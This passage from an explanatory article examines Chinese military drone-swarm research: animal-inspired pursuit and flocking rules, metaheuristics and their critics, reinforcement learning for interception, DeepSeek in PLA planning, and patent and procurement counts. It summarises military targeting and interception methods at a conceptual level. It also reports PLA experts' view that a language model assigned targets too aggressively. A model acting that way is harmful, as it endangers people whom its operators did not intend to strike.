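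Such a ring leaves wide gaps. If the seven drones split into groups of three, two and two, the three are about 87 m apart when evenly spaced around their target, and the drones in each pair are 100 m apart. A target could leave through the middle of an 87 m gap without coming within 43 m of a drone. To hold the target, the drones would have to keep shifting as it moved, or carry weapons that reach across the gap.

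The targets also notice the drones late, at 60 m. That is only 10 m outside the ring, which gives them half a second at a closing speed of 20 m/s. Beihang University claims a high probability of destroying the targets, but the method might not work against aircraft with better sensors, which would start to flee much sooner.

Real wolves often rely on stamina. *Coevolutionary attack and avoidance strategies in predators and grouping prey* (Cooper and Herbert-Read, 2026), a review of how predators attack groups, describes Alaskan wolves and African wild dogs chasing a herd until an old, sick or injured animal drops behind. Impalas caught by wild dogs had less fat in their bone marrow than average. This tactic would be hard to copy against a swarm of identical drones with full batteries, because none of them is likely to lose power before the others. Beihang's ring looks more like the review's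 example of spinner dolphins, which surround fish and crowd them to as much as 200 times their usual density before feeding.

### How hawks choose a bat

In the Journal's account, the hawk drones attack the most vulnerable aircraft. Swainson's hawks in New Mexico seem to do something simpler when they hunt the free-tailed bats of the Jornada Caves, a colony of 700,000 to 900,000, as they stream out in the evening. *Aerial attack strategies of hawks hunting bats* (Brighton, Zusi and colleagues, 2021) records the outcome of 239 attacks. Bats flying alone made up about 0.2% of the population but drew about 10% of the attacks, which looks like a preference for easy targets.

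However, the lone bats were no easier to catch. The hawks succeeded in 13% of attacks on them and 31% of attacks on the main column, a difference that could be due to chance. The type of attack mattered more. A steep dive multiplied the odds of a catch by about 3.5 compared with level flight, as did a sideways grab compared with a grab from above.

To find out what the hawks were steering towards, Brighton, Kloepper and colleagues reconstructed 62 final approaches from video for *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points* (2022). They fitted the flights with proportional navigation, the missile rule that Allen's simulated guards use in their last moments. The rule fitted better when the target was the fixed point where the bat ended up than when it was the bat's changing position, with a median error of 1.1% of the path length compared with 2.1%. Apparently, the hawks did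 not follow one particular bat but turned into the swarm and grabbed whichever bat they were about to hit. That bat is easy to pick out because it keeps a constant bearing while the others drift across the hawk's view. The same behaviour could explain the attacks on lone bats, since a hawk turning into a swarm meets the bats at the edge first.

Brighton and colleagues wrote that their results had implications for intercepting swarms of drones. But aiming at a fixed point in a swarm, as the hawks did, works only if the swarm is dense. A hawk that did this with five scattered drones would probably fly past them all. A hawk also needs only one catch for a meal, so succeeding in 31% of attacks overall was enough to feed the hawks, but defending drones have to stop every attacker.

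When chasing a single animal, peregrines and gyrfalcons follow it using proportional navigation. Harris's hawks, which gave their name to the paper by He, Huo and colleagues, add a second term that turns the bird towards its prey's current position. This mixed rule works better against prey that dodges erratically, and is simple enough for an engineer to program directly.

Plenty of evidence shows that some predators pick out unusual or weak prey, but the clearest examples of hunting the weak in Cooper and Herbert-Read's review are wolves, wild dogs and sailfish. Beihang's hawks, as the Journal describes them, choose their prey more as wolves do.

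### How pigeons respond to a falcon

Researchers can't control when a wild falcon attacks, so several recent studies have used a robotic one, a remote-controlled aircraft that looks and flies like a peregrine. In *A robotic falcon induces similar collective escape responses in different bird species*, Storms, Carere and colleagues (2024) used it to chase gulls, starlings, lapwings, and crows and their relatives. The robotic falcon set off collective escapes more often than an ordinary drone did.

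In *Absence of "selfish herd" dynamics in bird flocks under threat* (2021), Sankey, Storms and colleagues report 27 flights in which the robot falcon chased homing pigeons carrying GPS loggers, and 16 flights without it. The pigeons turned away from the falcon's direction of flight. The falcon's direction had the largest effect on their turns (0.44 on a standard scale), followed by their neighbours' direction (0.29), the direction of home (0.13) and the centre of the flock (0.12).

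Those last three influences correspond to w₂, w₄ and w₃ in the earlier flocking equation. The effect sizes suggest that a drone meant to act like a threatened pigeon should have a large w₂, much smaller values for w₃ and w₄, and an extra term for the pursuer's heading, although effect sizes aren't the same as weights. Such a drone might be a poor attacker, because it would have to arrive on time, unlike a pigeon flying home.

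The chased pigeons were no more drawn to the middle of the flock than the undisturbed ones. This contradicts the "selfish herd" theory, in which each animal tries to put others between itself and the predator. When the falcon came very close, some pigeons left the flock.

*Self-organization of collective escape in pigeon flocks* (Papadopoulou, Hildenbrandt and colleagues, 2022) used the GPS tracks to build a simulation. Each simulated pigeon responds to its seven nearest neighbours. Lining up with them has a weight of 10, avoiding a collision 5, and turning towards their centre 2.5. Turning away from the falcon's heading has a weight of 2 at any distance from the falcon.

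The real pigeons had turned away more often when the falcon was closer, as if they were judging the distance. The simulated pigeons did the same without any information about distance, because more of the flock agreed on which way to turn as the falcon approached. This is encouraging for drones because it means a very simple rule can produce a response that looks carefully judged. A drone following this rule would need to know its pursuer's heading but not its distance.

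Flocks sometimes split when escaping a predator. In a companion study, *Emergence of splits and collective turns in pigeon flocks under predation* (2022), Papadopoulou, Hildenbrandt and colleagues found that pigeon flocks sometimes split or turned together while the falcon was still far off. Starlings escape in more varied ways. In *A mechanistic understanding of collective escape in starling flocks* (2026), Papadopoulou, Hildenbrandt and colleagues filmed one part of a flock turning while another part dived. In their simulation, a flock split when a turn did not spread through it fast enough. A drone swarm with slow radio links might split in the same way.

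### The quarrel over animal names

Biologists can check a flocking rule against real birds, but nobody can check a search procedure, or metaheuristic, against the animal it is named after. Dokeroglu, Canturk and Kucukyilmaz (2025), in *A survey on pioneering metaheuristic algorithms between 2019 and 2024*, count more than 500 new metaheuristics in three decades, with over 150 from 2019 to 2024. *A Review on Influx of Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2025) sorts bio-inspired algorithms into eight groups, including predator-prey, and questions whether many are new.

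Some nature-inspired algorithms have turned out to be older methods described in new terms. *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics* (Fister, Hozjan and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases, including a proof that harmony search is a special case of evolution strategies, an older family of algorithms. Critics have also found nothing new in the firefly, bat and grey wolf algorithms.

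Beihang's own method is open to a similar objection. Particle swarm optimisation, which imitates flocking birds, gives each candidate x the movement

v_new = w·v + c₁r₁(x_best − x) + c₂r₂(p − x)

where p is the best answer that this particular candidate has found. Set c₁ to 1 and c₂ to 0, and let w shrink over time as e^(−Rt). The result is the map-and-compass phase of pigeon-inspired optimisation. The landmark phase, which discards the worse half of the candidates, is a real difference. But when Lei and Duan compared their pigeons with three kinds of particle swarm, they were testing them against close relatives.

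Another complaint is that many standard test functions have their best answer at zero, in the middle of the search space. A method that simply halved every number at each step would quickly reach the right answer on such a function without using any information about it, but would fail if the best answer lay elsewhere. *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* (Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) cites a study which found that many of these algorithms have a strong bias towards the centre. The coyote move does not have this bias because it uses only differences between coyotes, so if the whole problem shifts 10 km east, the proposed moves shift with it.

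Vermetten and colleagues tested 294 algorithm implementations in 1,411,200 runs on 24 functions, each with versions of two, five, ten and twenty variables. The best overall was BIPOP-CMA-ES, which is not named after an animal. A surprising number of the implementations struggled to beat random search, which did clearly better than over 30% of them on one function. A few lost to random search on every two-variable problem, probably because of programming errors.

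The same benchmark also gives some support to the other side. Cuckoo search did especially well, although critics had already shown that it was a reformulation of an older method. An unoriginal method can still be useful to an engineer who needs a route. Van der Spoel notes that the coyote algorithm had a better average result in the benchmark than both particle swarm optimisation and a method named after bees.

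Fister and colleagues offer a more direct defence, arguing that critics who say "algorithm A is B" should have to show that the two behave alike. In their test, one algorithm runs first, and a program then adjusts the other's settings to imitate it. The two count as equivalent only if measurements of their results and of their paths through the search space differ by less than 1%. Even among well-known algorithms, matches that close proved hard or impossible to find with limited computing power.

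This is a very demanding standard. Fister and colleagues themselves derive the same formula for an accelerated version of the firefly algorithm and an accelerated particle swarm. Two programs can also take different paths without either containing a new idea. Fister and colleagues also say they are not defending the flood of new metaphors.

A better defence is that some animal metaphors led to methods people still use. Vermetten and colleagues count ant colony optimisation among the successes. In that method, simulated ants build routes and leave a marker on each link, with more on the links of shorter routes. Later ants prefer links with more marker, so good links collect more of it even before any ant has combined them all in one route. The method can also be understood without the ants, as a shared record of which links have worked.

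Flocking rules have lasted for a similar reason. Each bird needs to know only what a few neighbours are doing, which is about as much information as a small drone can get from its own sensors and a short-range radio. Craig Reynolds published his rules in 1987 for simulated birds he called "boids", and the starling model of 2026 still builds on them.

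## How much of this is machine learning?

None of the programs in the Beihang papers and patents on hawks, pigeons and wolves, or in the newer work below, learns from recordings of real animals. Engineers wrote the animal behaviour in by hand, and the few programs that do learn are trained on simulated drones. The word "trains" in the Journal's headline wrongly suggests a machine that studies hawks and learns to hunt as they do.

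The flocking equation from the hawk-pigeon model, which has four weights, illustrates the difference between rules, optimisation and learning. If an engineer chooses fixed weights, the drone follows written rules. Optimisation keeps the equation but searches for better weights. For example, a metaheuristic such as pigeon-inspired optimisation could try many sets and keep whichever does best in simulated fights. Reinforcement learning can replace the equation with a neural network, whose many internal numbers the program adjusts by trial and error to earn more reward. The trained network is a policy, which turns whatever the drone senses into its next action. A language model produces text, such as a plan of attack.

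By this measure, the hawk-pigeon game of Ruan and colleagues consists mainly of written rules, and Lei and Duan's work adds optimisation.

*Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms*, a recent Chinese review of animal models combined with reinforcement learning, describes how researchers extract patterns from the way a group of animals moves, express them as equations, and convert the equations into rules for drones. Reinforcement learning can then improve the rules using simulations, though animal data may shape the original equations. A network could instead learn directly from animals, for example by training on GPS tracks of hawks to predict each bird's next turn, which engineers call imitation learning.

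### How a drone learns to chase

Jin, Tian and colleagues combined Reynolds's flocking rules with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, in *Enhanced UAV Pursuit-Evasion Using Boids Modelling* (2024). Most of them worked at Xi'an Jiaotong University, with co-authors at Beihang and CETC.

The system has two networks. The "actor" receives the positions, orientations and velocities of the drones and outputs a velocity for the pursuer, which a conventional controller turns into rotor speeds. The "critic" estimates how much reward the pursuer will collect from then on. Before training, neither network contains any information about pursuit.

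Suppose a move brings the pursuer 2 m closer to its target and earns 2 points, and the critic values the new position at 10 points. Future points count for a little less than immediate ones, say 90%, so the move was worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 points. If the critic had put it at 8, its error was 3. In general, the program tries to shrink the square of

r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward, γ is the 90%, and Q is the critic's estimate for a situation s and a move a, with s′ and a′ for the next ones. The program also nudges the actor towards moves that the critic rates more highly. After many simulated chases, the actor has a policy that nobody wrote down.

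The reward determines what the pursuer learns. With one pursuer and one evader, the pursuer earns points for every metre it closes on the evader and a large bonus for a capture. The bonus alone would teach it very little at first, because an untrained pursuer almost never makes a capture. Points for distance are also hard to exploit. A pursuer that starts 50 m away and ends up 5 m away earns points for 45 m whatever route it takes, so backing off and approaching again earns nothing extra (apart from the small effect of γ).

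Jin and colleagues also used self-play, in which the two sides take turns learning. Once the pursuer catches the evader repeatedly, training switches to the evader until it can escape, before switching back. The team then ran batches of 20 chases in a physics simulator that included drag and collisions. The table gives the number of captures per batch.

| Evader's behaviour | Pursuer with self-play | Pursuer without self-play |
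|---|---|---|
| Flies straight at constant speed | 20 | 14–18 |
| Moves at random | 15–17 | fewer than 5 |
| Learned to escape through self-play | 6–9 | 3–5 |

Self-play helped, but the better pursuer still failed in more than half its chases once the evader had learned too. A real enemy is more likely to resemble that evader than one flying in a straight line.

The definition of a capture is also strange. The pursuer had to stay within 3 cm of the evader for more than 5 s, within a 20 s time limit. If the 3 cm is the distance between the drones' centres, two ordinary quadcopters would collide before they got that close. An interceptor with a warhead or a net would not have to meet so strict a standard, so these capture rates are poor evidence of how often a weapon would work.

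### What the flocking rules add

With several pursuers, the flocking rules are used in two places. A low-level layer, working alongside a geometrical method based on circles of Apollonius, applies them directly to the drones to keep the pursuers apart and lined up. The rules also shape the reward. Each pursuer is rewarded for getting closer to the evader and penalised for crowding its neighbours, and the whole group is rewarded when its centre is close to the evader.

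That last term teaches the pursuers to surround the evader. Four pursuers bunched together 10 m to one side have their centre 10 m from the evader. If they spread out into a square around it, each can still be 10 m away, but their centre is on the evader and the group gets the full reward. A square a kilometre wide would get the same reward from this term, so each pursuer also needs its own reward for closing in.

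Jin and colleagues compared the full system with four other learning methods over five batches of 20 chases. With one pursuer and one evader, the full system averaged 17 captures per batch, compared with 10 to 15 for the other methods. With several pursuers and one evader, it averaged 19, compared with 12 to 17.

It's hard to credit the bird-inspired rules with much of this. A lone pursuer has no flockmates to avoid or align with, so its lead must come from something else, probably self-play or the geometry. The lead over the best rival, 17 to 15, is also small enough to be due to chance. Flocking rules could have helped the groups, but the comparison changes several things at once. In one simulation, pursuers that learned without guidance from the bird algorithm still surrounded the evader, although they then oscillated around it.

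### A pigeon search with a neural network

Beihang researchers have also added learning to pigeon-inspired optimisation itself. *Swarm Maneuver Decision Method Based on Learning-Aided Evolutionary Pigeon-Inspired Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a co-author from the Shenyang Aircraft Design and Research Institute, which designs fighters for the PLA. The drones it simulates start at around 4,000 m and fire missiles, so they are closer to uncrewed fighters than to quadcopters.

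Each drone chooses from a library of 21 manoeuvres that engineers wrote in advance. As in Lei and Duan's work, a formula scores the drone's position relative to the enemy. The program predicts the enemy's replies and looks for the sequence of manoeuvres that leaves its own side best off even if the enemy replies well. If the enemy has the same 21 options, there are 21 × 21 = 441 possible combinations for one exchange and about 86 million for three, so the program uses the pigeon method to search only some of these sequences.

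The neural network speeds up this search. Whenever a candidate answer improves, the program stores the old and new versions as a pair. While the search is still running, it trains the network on these pairs and uses it to propose improvements to other candidates. This is machine learning, but the training data come from the program's own successful steps. The network learns how to search better, and doesn't change the manoeuvres or the scoring formula that the engineers wrote.

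Sun and colleagues ran 100 one-on-one fights from balanced starting positions against each of four other search methods.

| Opponent's method | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pigeon-inspired optimisation | 50 | 22 | 28 |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 51 | 25 | 24 |
| Sparrow search | 62 | 13 | 25 |
| Genetic algorithm | 58 | 14 | 28 |

According to the paper's abstract, the method's average win rate is 36.7% higher than that of similar algorithms. This is a lead in percentage points, since it matches the gap between the method's average wins (55.25) and average losses (18.5). The method won about three quarters of the fights that had a winner, a solid result against these opponents. But all four opponents were metaheuristics, and none was a learned policy or a human pilot. The statistics also come from duels, although the paper's title refers to swarms. For larger fights,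 such as 6 against 10, Sun and colleagues show individual runs.

They preferred a search method partly because deep learning needs so much training and computing power that, in their view, it is hard to use outside the laboratory. They also acknowledged their own method's limits. Battlefield information is normally incomplete, they wrote, and this could cause algorithms that need complete information to calculate their scores to fail. They added that their simulations could not represent performance on a real battlefield.

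Coyotes appear only as candidate answers, with one possible exception in the paper. Sun and colleagues say they modelled target assignment on the way coyotes hunt in groups. If one drone is too weak to destroy a target, several attack together, and each is more likely to join if the target is valuable and close. However, the work they cite for the idea is about grey wolves, so "coyote" may just be a loose translation.

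### Learned rules and lost explanations

The Chinese review sorts the combinations of animal models and reinforcement learning by how much they leave to the learning. In the most cautious approach, engineers keep the flocking equation and the program learns only its weights. This preserves the stability of the original rules, but training becomes unstable in large swarms. Other engineers put the animal behaviour into the reward and let the rules emerge, which adapts better to new situations but produces a "black box" whose decisions are hard to explain. The most elaborate systems learn in layers, with one level planning for the whole swarm, another assigning roles and a third flying each drone, but it is difficult to get the layers to work together.

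Most of the groups in the review's comparison are small. A system with a completion rate above 91% on cooperative combat tasks had three drones and needed 60,000 rounds of training. Others had between 8 and 32. The largest group, with 60 members, comes from a 2019 model by Hahn and colleagues, in which the members were trained only to survive and flocking emerged every time. This reverses Beihang's approach, because the animals' problem of survival produced the behaviour without anyone writing a rule for it. *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* still describes a use for written rules, as a starting strategy and a safety limit that learning can refine.

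Some swarm combat methods are not modelled on animals. In *Collaborative maneuvering decision-making method in multi-unmanned plane air combat game countermeasure*, a patent application from Shenyang Aerospace University, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward drones for surviving, shooting down enemies and cooperating. A separate network predicts the enemy's next action and how reliable that prediction is. The researchers present this as a remedy for earlier learning methods, which react late when an opponent suddenly changes tactics.

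### DeepSeek and the planners

*A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides swarm combat into four tasks: assessing the situation, inferring the enemy's intentions, planning the mission and choosing manoeuvres. The methods of Jin, Sun and Wu mostly concern choosing manoeuvres. Language models have so far appeared mainly in work on the other three tasks.

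The best-known reports concern DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download and adapt. For *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, a Reuters article, Baptista and Potkin (2025) reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. They found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A Beihang patent filing described using DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions against "low, slow, small" targets, meaning drones and light aircraft. They do not specify whether the model would run on the drones or on the ground. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in these documents existed.

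In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. They call the adoption "nascent". These documents are a tiny share of the total, since the PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million over six months. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found PLA patent applications for using generative AI to write intelligence reports and process satellite images, not to fly drones.

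Size is one obstacle to putting such a model on a drone. Cheung and Lau cite experts at a PLA artillery and air defence academy who considered DeepSeek's R1 model too big for small autonomous platforms. The experts thought the "more compact" V3 would suit such platforms better, but warned that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. The comparison is puzzling, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and released both with 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would take up 671 GB of memory, far more than a small drone carries. The experts may have been thinking of a cut-down version.

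Large language models are also too slow to keep a drone level in a gust of wind. They can take seconds to answer, while a quadcopter's flight controller typically corrects the motors hundreds of times a second. A language model could still assign a swarm an area to search.

### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

In May 2025, Xi'an Technological University announced a planning system that used DeepSeek. According to Reuters, the university's researchers said the system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this.

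Accounts closer to the announcement describe a different task. dev.ua's *Chinese scientists have created an AI military scenario generator* (2025), citing the Global Times, and GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025), citing the university's website, both report that the system generates scenarios. A scenario sets out the terrain, the forces and the order of events so that a simulator can simulate the battle. Writing 10,000 scenarios is much easier than working out who would win each one or what a commander should do.

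The comparison with people also looks doubtful. To produce 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours, planners would have to finish one about every 17 seconds, which no staff could do properly. The 48 hours is more likely the time they need for one scenario or a handful. The machine's rate is 4.8 milliseconds per scenario, which would be remarkable if a language model wrote each one from scratch, but not if it wrote a few templates and ordinary software varied the numbers.

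Fu Yanfang, the professor who led that team, is also the first inventor on a later patent application from the same university, which connects a language model to a swarm more directly. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster offshore burst prevention decision-making method*, filed it in January 2026. "Burst prevention" is evidently a machine translation of a Chinese term for breaking through defences, in this case at sea. The method works as follows:

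1. A language model looks up similar tactics in a military knowledge base. It drafts a long-term plan with routes, groupings, timings and the use of radio frequencies.
2. It also drafts additions to the reward, so that the drones earn points for following military rules as well as for completing the mission.
3. In a simulation, reinforcement learning finds the drones' immediate tactics under that plan and reward.
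4. The simulated enemy tries new tactics, and the language model revises the plan in response.
5. The program runs the revised plan in different conditions and keeps the tactics that perform best.
6. A small "student" network learns to imitate both the language model and the learned tactics, and each drone carries a copy.

Fu and colleagues want to separate long-term planning from split-second reactions because a single network tends to do one at the expense of the other. It may drift far off course while dodging every missile, or stay on course and fly into one.

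The last step makes planning and control harder to separate. The large model stays on the ground, but the student network on board the drones reproduces some of its decisions. The large model's influence on the reward may matter even more. PLA experts faulted V3's target assignments for favouring aggressive attacks. If the language model drafts a reward with the same fault, the drones will practise such attacks in every simulated battle before anyone flies them.

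## What do the patent filings and tenders show?

The Journal counted at least 930 patent filings on swarm intelligence published by Chinese defence contractors, military institutes and military-linked universities between the start of 2022 and Chin's article in January 2026. About 60 were published in the United States over the same period, and according to Inbox.lv, Chinese organisations filed at least 10 of those. Fu and colleagues almost certainly filed too late to be included in the Journal's count.

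China has more than 15 filings for every one in the United States, or nearly 19 if the 10 Chinese filings in the US total are left out. BGR attributes all 60 US filings to "U.S. engineers", although at least ten of them are Chinese.

The two totals also seem to cover different groups of applicants. The Chinese total of 930 covers only certain kinds of applicant and would leave out drone firms without military ties, while the American total apparently includes anyone who filed in the United States, whether military or civilian. This difference probably understates China's lead, but most of the comparison's other weaknesses exaggerate it.

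### Fifteen to one

A patent applies only where it is granted, so inventors normally file at home first. Filing abroad means paying for lawyers and translators, and economists often treat it as a sign that the owner expects the invention to be worth something. A PLA institute has no American customers and little reason to file in the United States. The Journal is therefore comparing Chinese organisations' filings in China with everyone's filings in the United States, where most of those organisations would never file. The Chinese filings in the United States, at least a sixth of the total there, may be more interesting, because somebody thought them worth the extra cost.

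A filing is also only a request for a patent. China's patent office normally publishes an application for an invention 18 months after it arrives, or sooner if the applicant asks, whether or not an examiner approves it. The examiner checks whether the idea is new, is more than an obvious step and could be put to use, but nobody at the office flies the drones to test them.

The Chinese and US totals both omit secret filings. The US government can order an inventor to keep an application secret on national security grounds, and more than 5,000 such orders are in force across all technologies. American applicants who do not file abroad can also ask the patent office not to publish their applications until it grants the patent. China has a separate system of secret patents for national defence inventions. The most sensitive swarm work in both countries is probably missing, and outsiders cannot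 tell which total would grow more if that work were included.

For years, Chinese local governments subsidised patent applications, and universities counted patents when deciding on promotions. In January 2021 the national patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by mid-year and to end payments for granted patents by 2025. Because of the 18-month publication delay, some applications published in early 2022 date from 2020, when subsidies were still available. The subsidies may have inflated the early part of the Journal's count, though nobody has measured by how much.

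The PLA is the only lawful buyer of swarm combat systems in China, so the owner of a patent on one has few rivals to sue and a single, very powerful customer. The patent may matter more as credit for the inventors and as support for the next contract bid than as a legal right.

*China Leads the World in AI Patents*, from SCCEI, Stanford University's centre on the Chinese economy, gives a mixed assessment of the quality of Chinese AI patents in general, finding that China leads in number but "still learns more from America". It also describes different groups of applicants in the two countries. In the United States, IBM and Microsoft rank first and second in almost every branch of AI, and neither is mainly a weapons maker. In China, Tencent and Baidu lead most branches, but state-owned companies are also prominent. A low American total for swarm patents could partly reflect which firms choose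 to patent, since a firm can also protect its software by keeping the code secret.

These caveats don't fully account for a gap of 15 to 1. Chinese military-linked engineers are clearly doing a great deal of work on swarms and publishing much of it, but the ratio is a poor measure of how far ahead that work has put them.

A country that is catching up may well file more patents than the one ahead of it. In July 2025, three and a half years into the period the Journal counted, Ditter still described China as having largely lagged behind the leading military powers in uncrewed systems, particularly in drone-swarm research.

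### What the search terms catch

Patent counts depend on the search terms used, and Chinese has several terms for a swarm. *Jiqun*, meaning a group or cluster, is common in patent titles, which is why the English versions of Beihang's titles use "unmanned aerial vehicle cluster". *Fengqun* means a swarm of bees, and *qunti zhineng* means swarm intelligence, or intelligent behaviour by a group. A search for "swarm" in English translations could miss all of Beihang's filings based on wolves, hawks and pigeons.

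A search for "swarm intelligence" can also return irrelevant results. Computer scientists use the same phrase for a family of search algorithms, including particle swarm and ant colony optimisation, that are unrelated to drones unless somebody applies them to drones. The Harbin Institute of Technology is one of the Seven Sons, but its engineers also work on civilian problems. If they used particle swarm optimisation to schedule a factory, a careless search would count that work as drone swarm research.

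A search that works well on Chinese titles may find too few American patents, because patent lawyers like phrases such as "a plurality of unmanned vehicles", and engineers may write "collaborative autonomy" or "multi-agent control" for much the same thing.

The count depends on the dates searched as well as the search terms. The three Beihang applications described earlier date from 2019 and 2021, so a search limited to applications published since 2022 would leave out all three. If the office later granted one of them, a search that included grants would find it. An invention whose application and grant were both published after January 2022 has two records and could be counted twice. Many applications filed after the middle of 2024 had not yet reached the 18-month mark when Chin's article appeared.

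Inbox.lv and Brane Space repeat the Journal's totals but not the search terms behind them, so their readers cannot tell how the Journal dealt with any of this.

Removing irrelevant and duplicate records can greatly reduce a patent count. If a hypothetical search returned 500 records and a quarter were irrelevant, 375 would remain. If 100 inventions appeared twice among those, once as an application and once as a grant, there would be only 275 separate inventions.

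The raw count of 500 swarm patents is 82% too high. If the Journal's 930 were also a raw count and shrank in the same proportion, about 510 would remain. But the Journal may have already cleaned its list, and its American total might shrink too.

Counting only grants would also give a smaller total, because many of the later applications were probably still awaiting examination. Inbox.lv mentions "hundreds" of swarm patents issued in recent years to Chinese defence companies and military-linked universities, but gives no exact number.

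Sorting the patents by purpose is also hard. Software that divides a search area among 50 drones can divide a list of targets among them too, and calling it a coordination method doesn't rule out that use. Attack methods are also the most likely to be covered by China's secret patents, so a count of public patents on attack could be far too low.

Academic papers also provide public evidence of this work. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, surveyed a range of them and compared swarms with manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed aircraft work alongside drones. According to FlightGlobal, it concluded that neither was "fully realised", but that the PLA's ideas about swarms were probably more mature and more likely to be used in a near-term conflict, possibly because so many Chinese organisations are working on the technology. On that reading, the number of papers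 and patents has some value as a forecast, even if few of the individual inventions are ever used in flight.

### What the PLA pays for

Procurement notices come from the customer, so they are better evidence than patents of what the PLA wants.

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, published in 2021, drew on more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, about 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts. More than a third of the 343 were for intelligent and autonomous vehicles, including swarms of fixed-wing drones, so the PLA was already buying some swarm equipment in 2020.

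In a newer study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA had awarded in 2023 and 2024. That is about eight times the earlier count of 343, but much of the difference could come from how the contracts were counted rather than from an increase in AI contracting. The newer set covers two years instead of one, and the researchers used language models as well as keywords to decide what was AI-related. Their definition includes anything that supports the development or use of AI or autonomous technology, from drones to virtual reality and logistics software.

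The trend is more reliable within the newer set, although contracts are missing for the first four months of 2023. The researchers found 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 from the same months of 2024. They give the increase as 16%, but it is 20%. The value of the contracts rose less, by 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

These are small sums for an army. Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 stated a price, and the average was about $256,000, enough for a prototype, some software or a modest research project. Together they came to $535.5 million over two years, or about $268 million a year, which is roughly 0.1% of even a $250 billion annual defence budget. Because the set leaves out classified contracts, McFaul and colleagues say that it almost certainly underestimates the PLA's AI buying and is not representative of it.

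The winners of these contracts give some idea of who might build a swarm. State-owned companies and defence-linked research institutions made up 11 of the top 15. They included CETC, which sells swarm systems, and the Seven Sons were also among the leading suppliers. But nearly three quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded since 2010. These companies won 764 contracts in total, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

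Even small contracts can attract many bidders, partly because a firm that does well on a public contract may later be invited to bid for work that the PLA does not advertise. Altogether, 3,789 organisations bid for the work and 1,560 won at least one contract. A $200,000 order for swarm software might therefore lead to no further work, or it might be the last public record of a much bigger programme.

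### A wish list

Award notices usually have less technical detail than the requests that come before them. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that CSET gathered from the same two years, in which the PLA described what it wanted and invited companies to bid. That is about three requests for every award notice in the earlier study. Requests don't always lead to purchases, but this ratio doesn't mean that two thirds of the requests failed, because the two sets are incomplete in different ways.

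Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. The researchers found none for a major weapon system. They took this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting, building quick prototypes, and trying to reach commercial firms that had not worked for it before.

In one request directly relevant to swarms, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. The distance is more remarkable than the number, because an enemy would have plenty of opportunity to jam a link that long. In another request, the PLA asked for a system that would support deep reinforcement learning and accept corrections from people or software while running. Such a system would be closer to the learned policies of Jin and colleagues than to Beihang's written rules.

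Probasco and colleagues set aside most of the requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later work. They chose not to count requests by technique or task because some documents were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks, so totals might have misled readers. This approach is more cautious than that of most patent counts.

The same three researchers described a wider range of documents in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, these include work on drone swarms that find and track targets and coordinate attacks on their own, along with requests for robot dogs and humanoid robots. This is the closest the procurement records come to the hawk-modelled drones described by the Journal. According to the essay, the PLA also lacks much of the data it needs to train military AI,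 such as classified pictures of military equipment and the electronic signatures of radars.

### Four hundred decibels

The Journal's article describes a 2024 tender for a mobile psychological-warfare system. According to Brane Space's summary, the plans included using AI to generate deepfake videos and lasers to project them onto buildings. An uncrewed ground vehicle would also blast people with sound at 400 decibels, loud enough to rupture their eardrums. Bresnick called it a "fever dream", a phrase that Brane Space extends to decades of Chinese military ambition.

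The sound is impossible. Every 10 decibels multiplies the intensity by ten, starting from 10⁻¹² watts per square metre at the threshold of hearing, so 400 decibels would be

10⁻¹² × 10⁴⁰ = 10²⁸ watts per square metre

The Sun's entire output is about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. A loudspeaker one metre square would need the power of 25 Suns. At sea level an ordinary sound wave can't exceed about 194 decibels, because at that point the low-pressure half of the wave is already a vacuum. Eardrums can rupture below that level.

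The figure might be a misprint, either by the PLA office or by someone who copied it later. If it really was in the tender, an official published a requirement that nobody had checked against basic physics, and a company may have bid for it anyway. Bresnick's explanation, quoted by Brane Space, helps make sense of this: the PLA wants to find out whether any company can supply such a system in a form fit for mass production. A buyer who does not know what the market can supply may ask for too much to find out what companies will offer.

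Apart from the decibels, the idea is less far-fetched. The PLA evidently wants equipment of this general kind, since Probasco and colleagues found three requests for it. One was for portable deepfake systems to use alongside translating loudspeakers, drones that make public announcements and vehicle-mounted speakers. Another was for portable deepfake systems for Tibet. A third described a library of fake samples, built from video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, that operators could use to swap the faces in a video.

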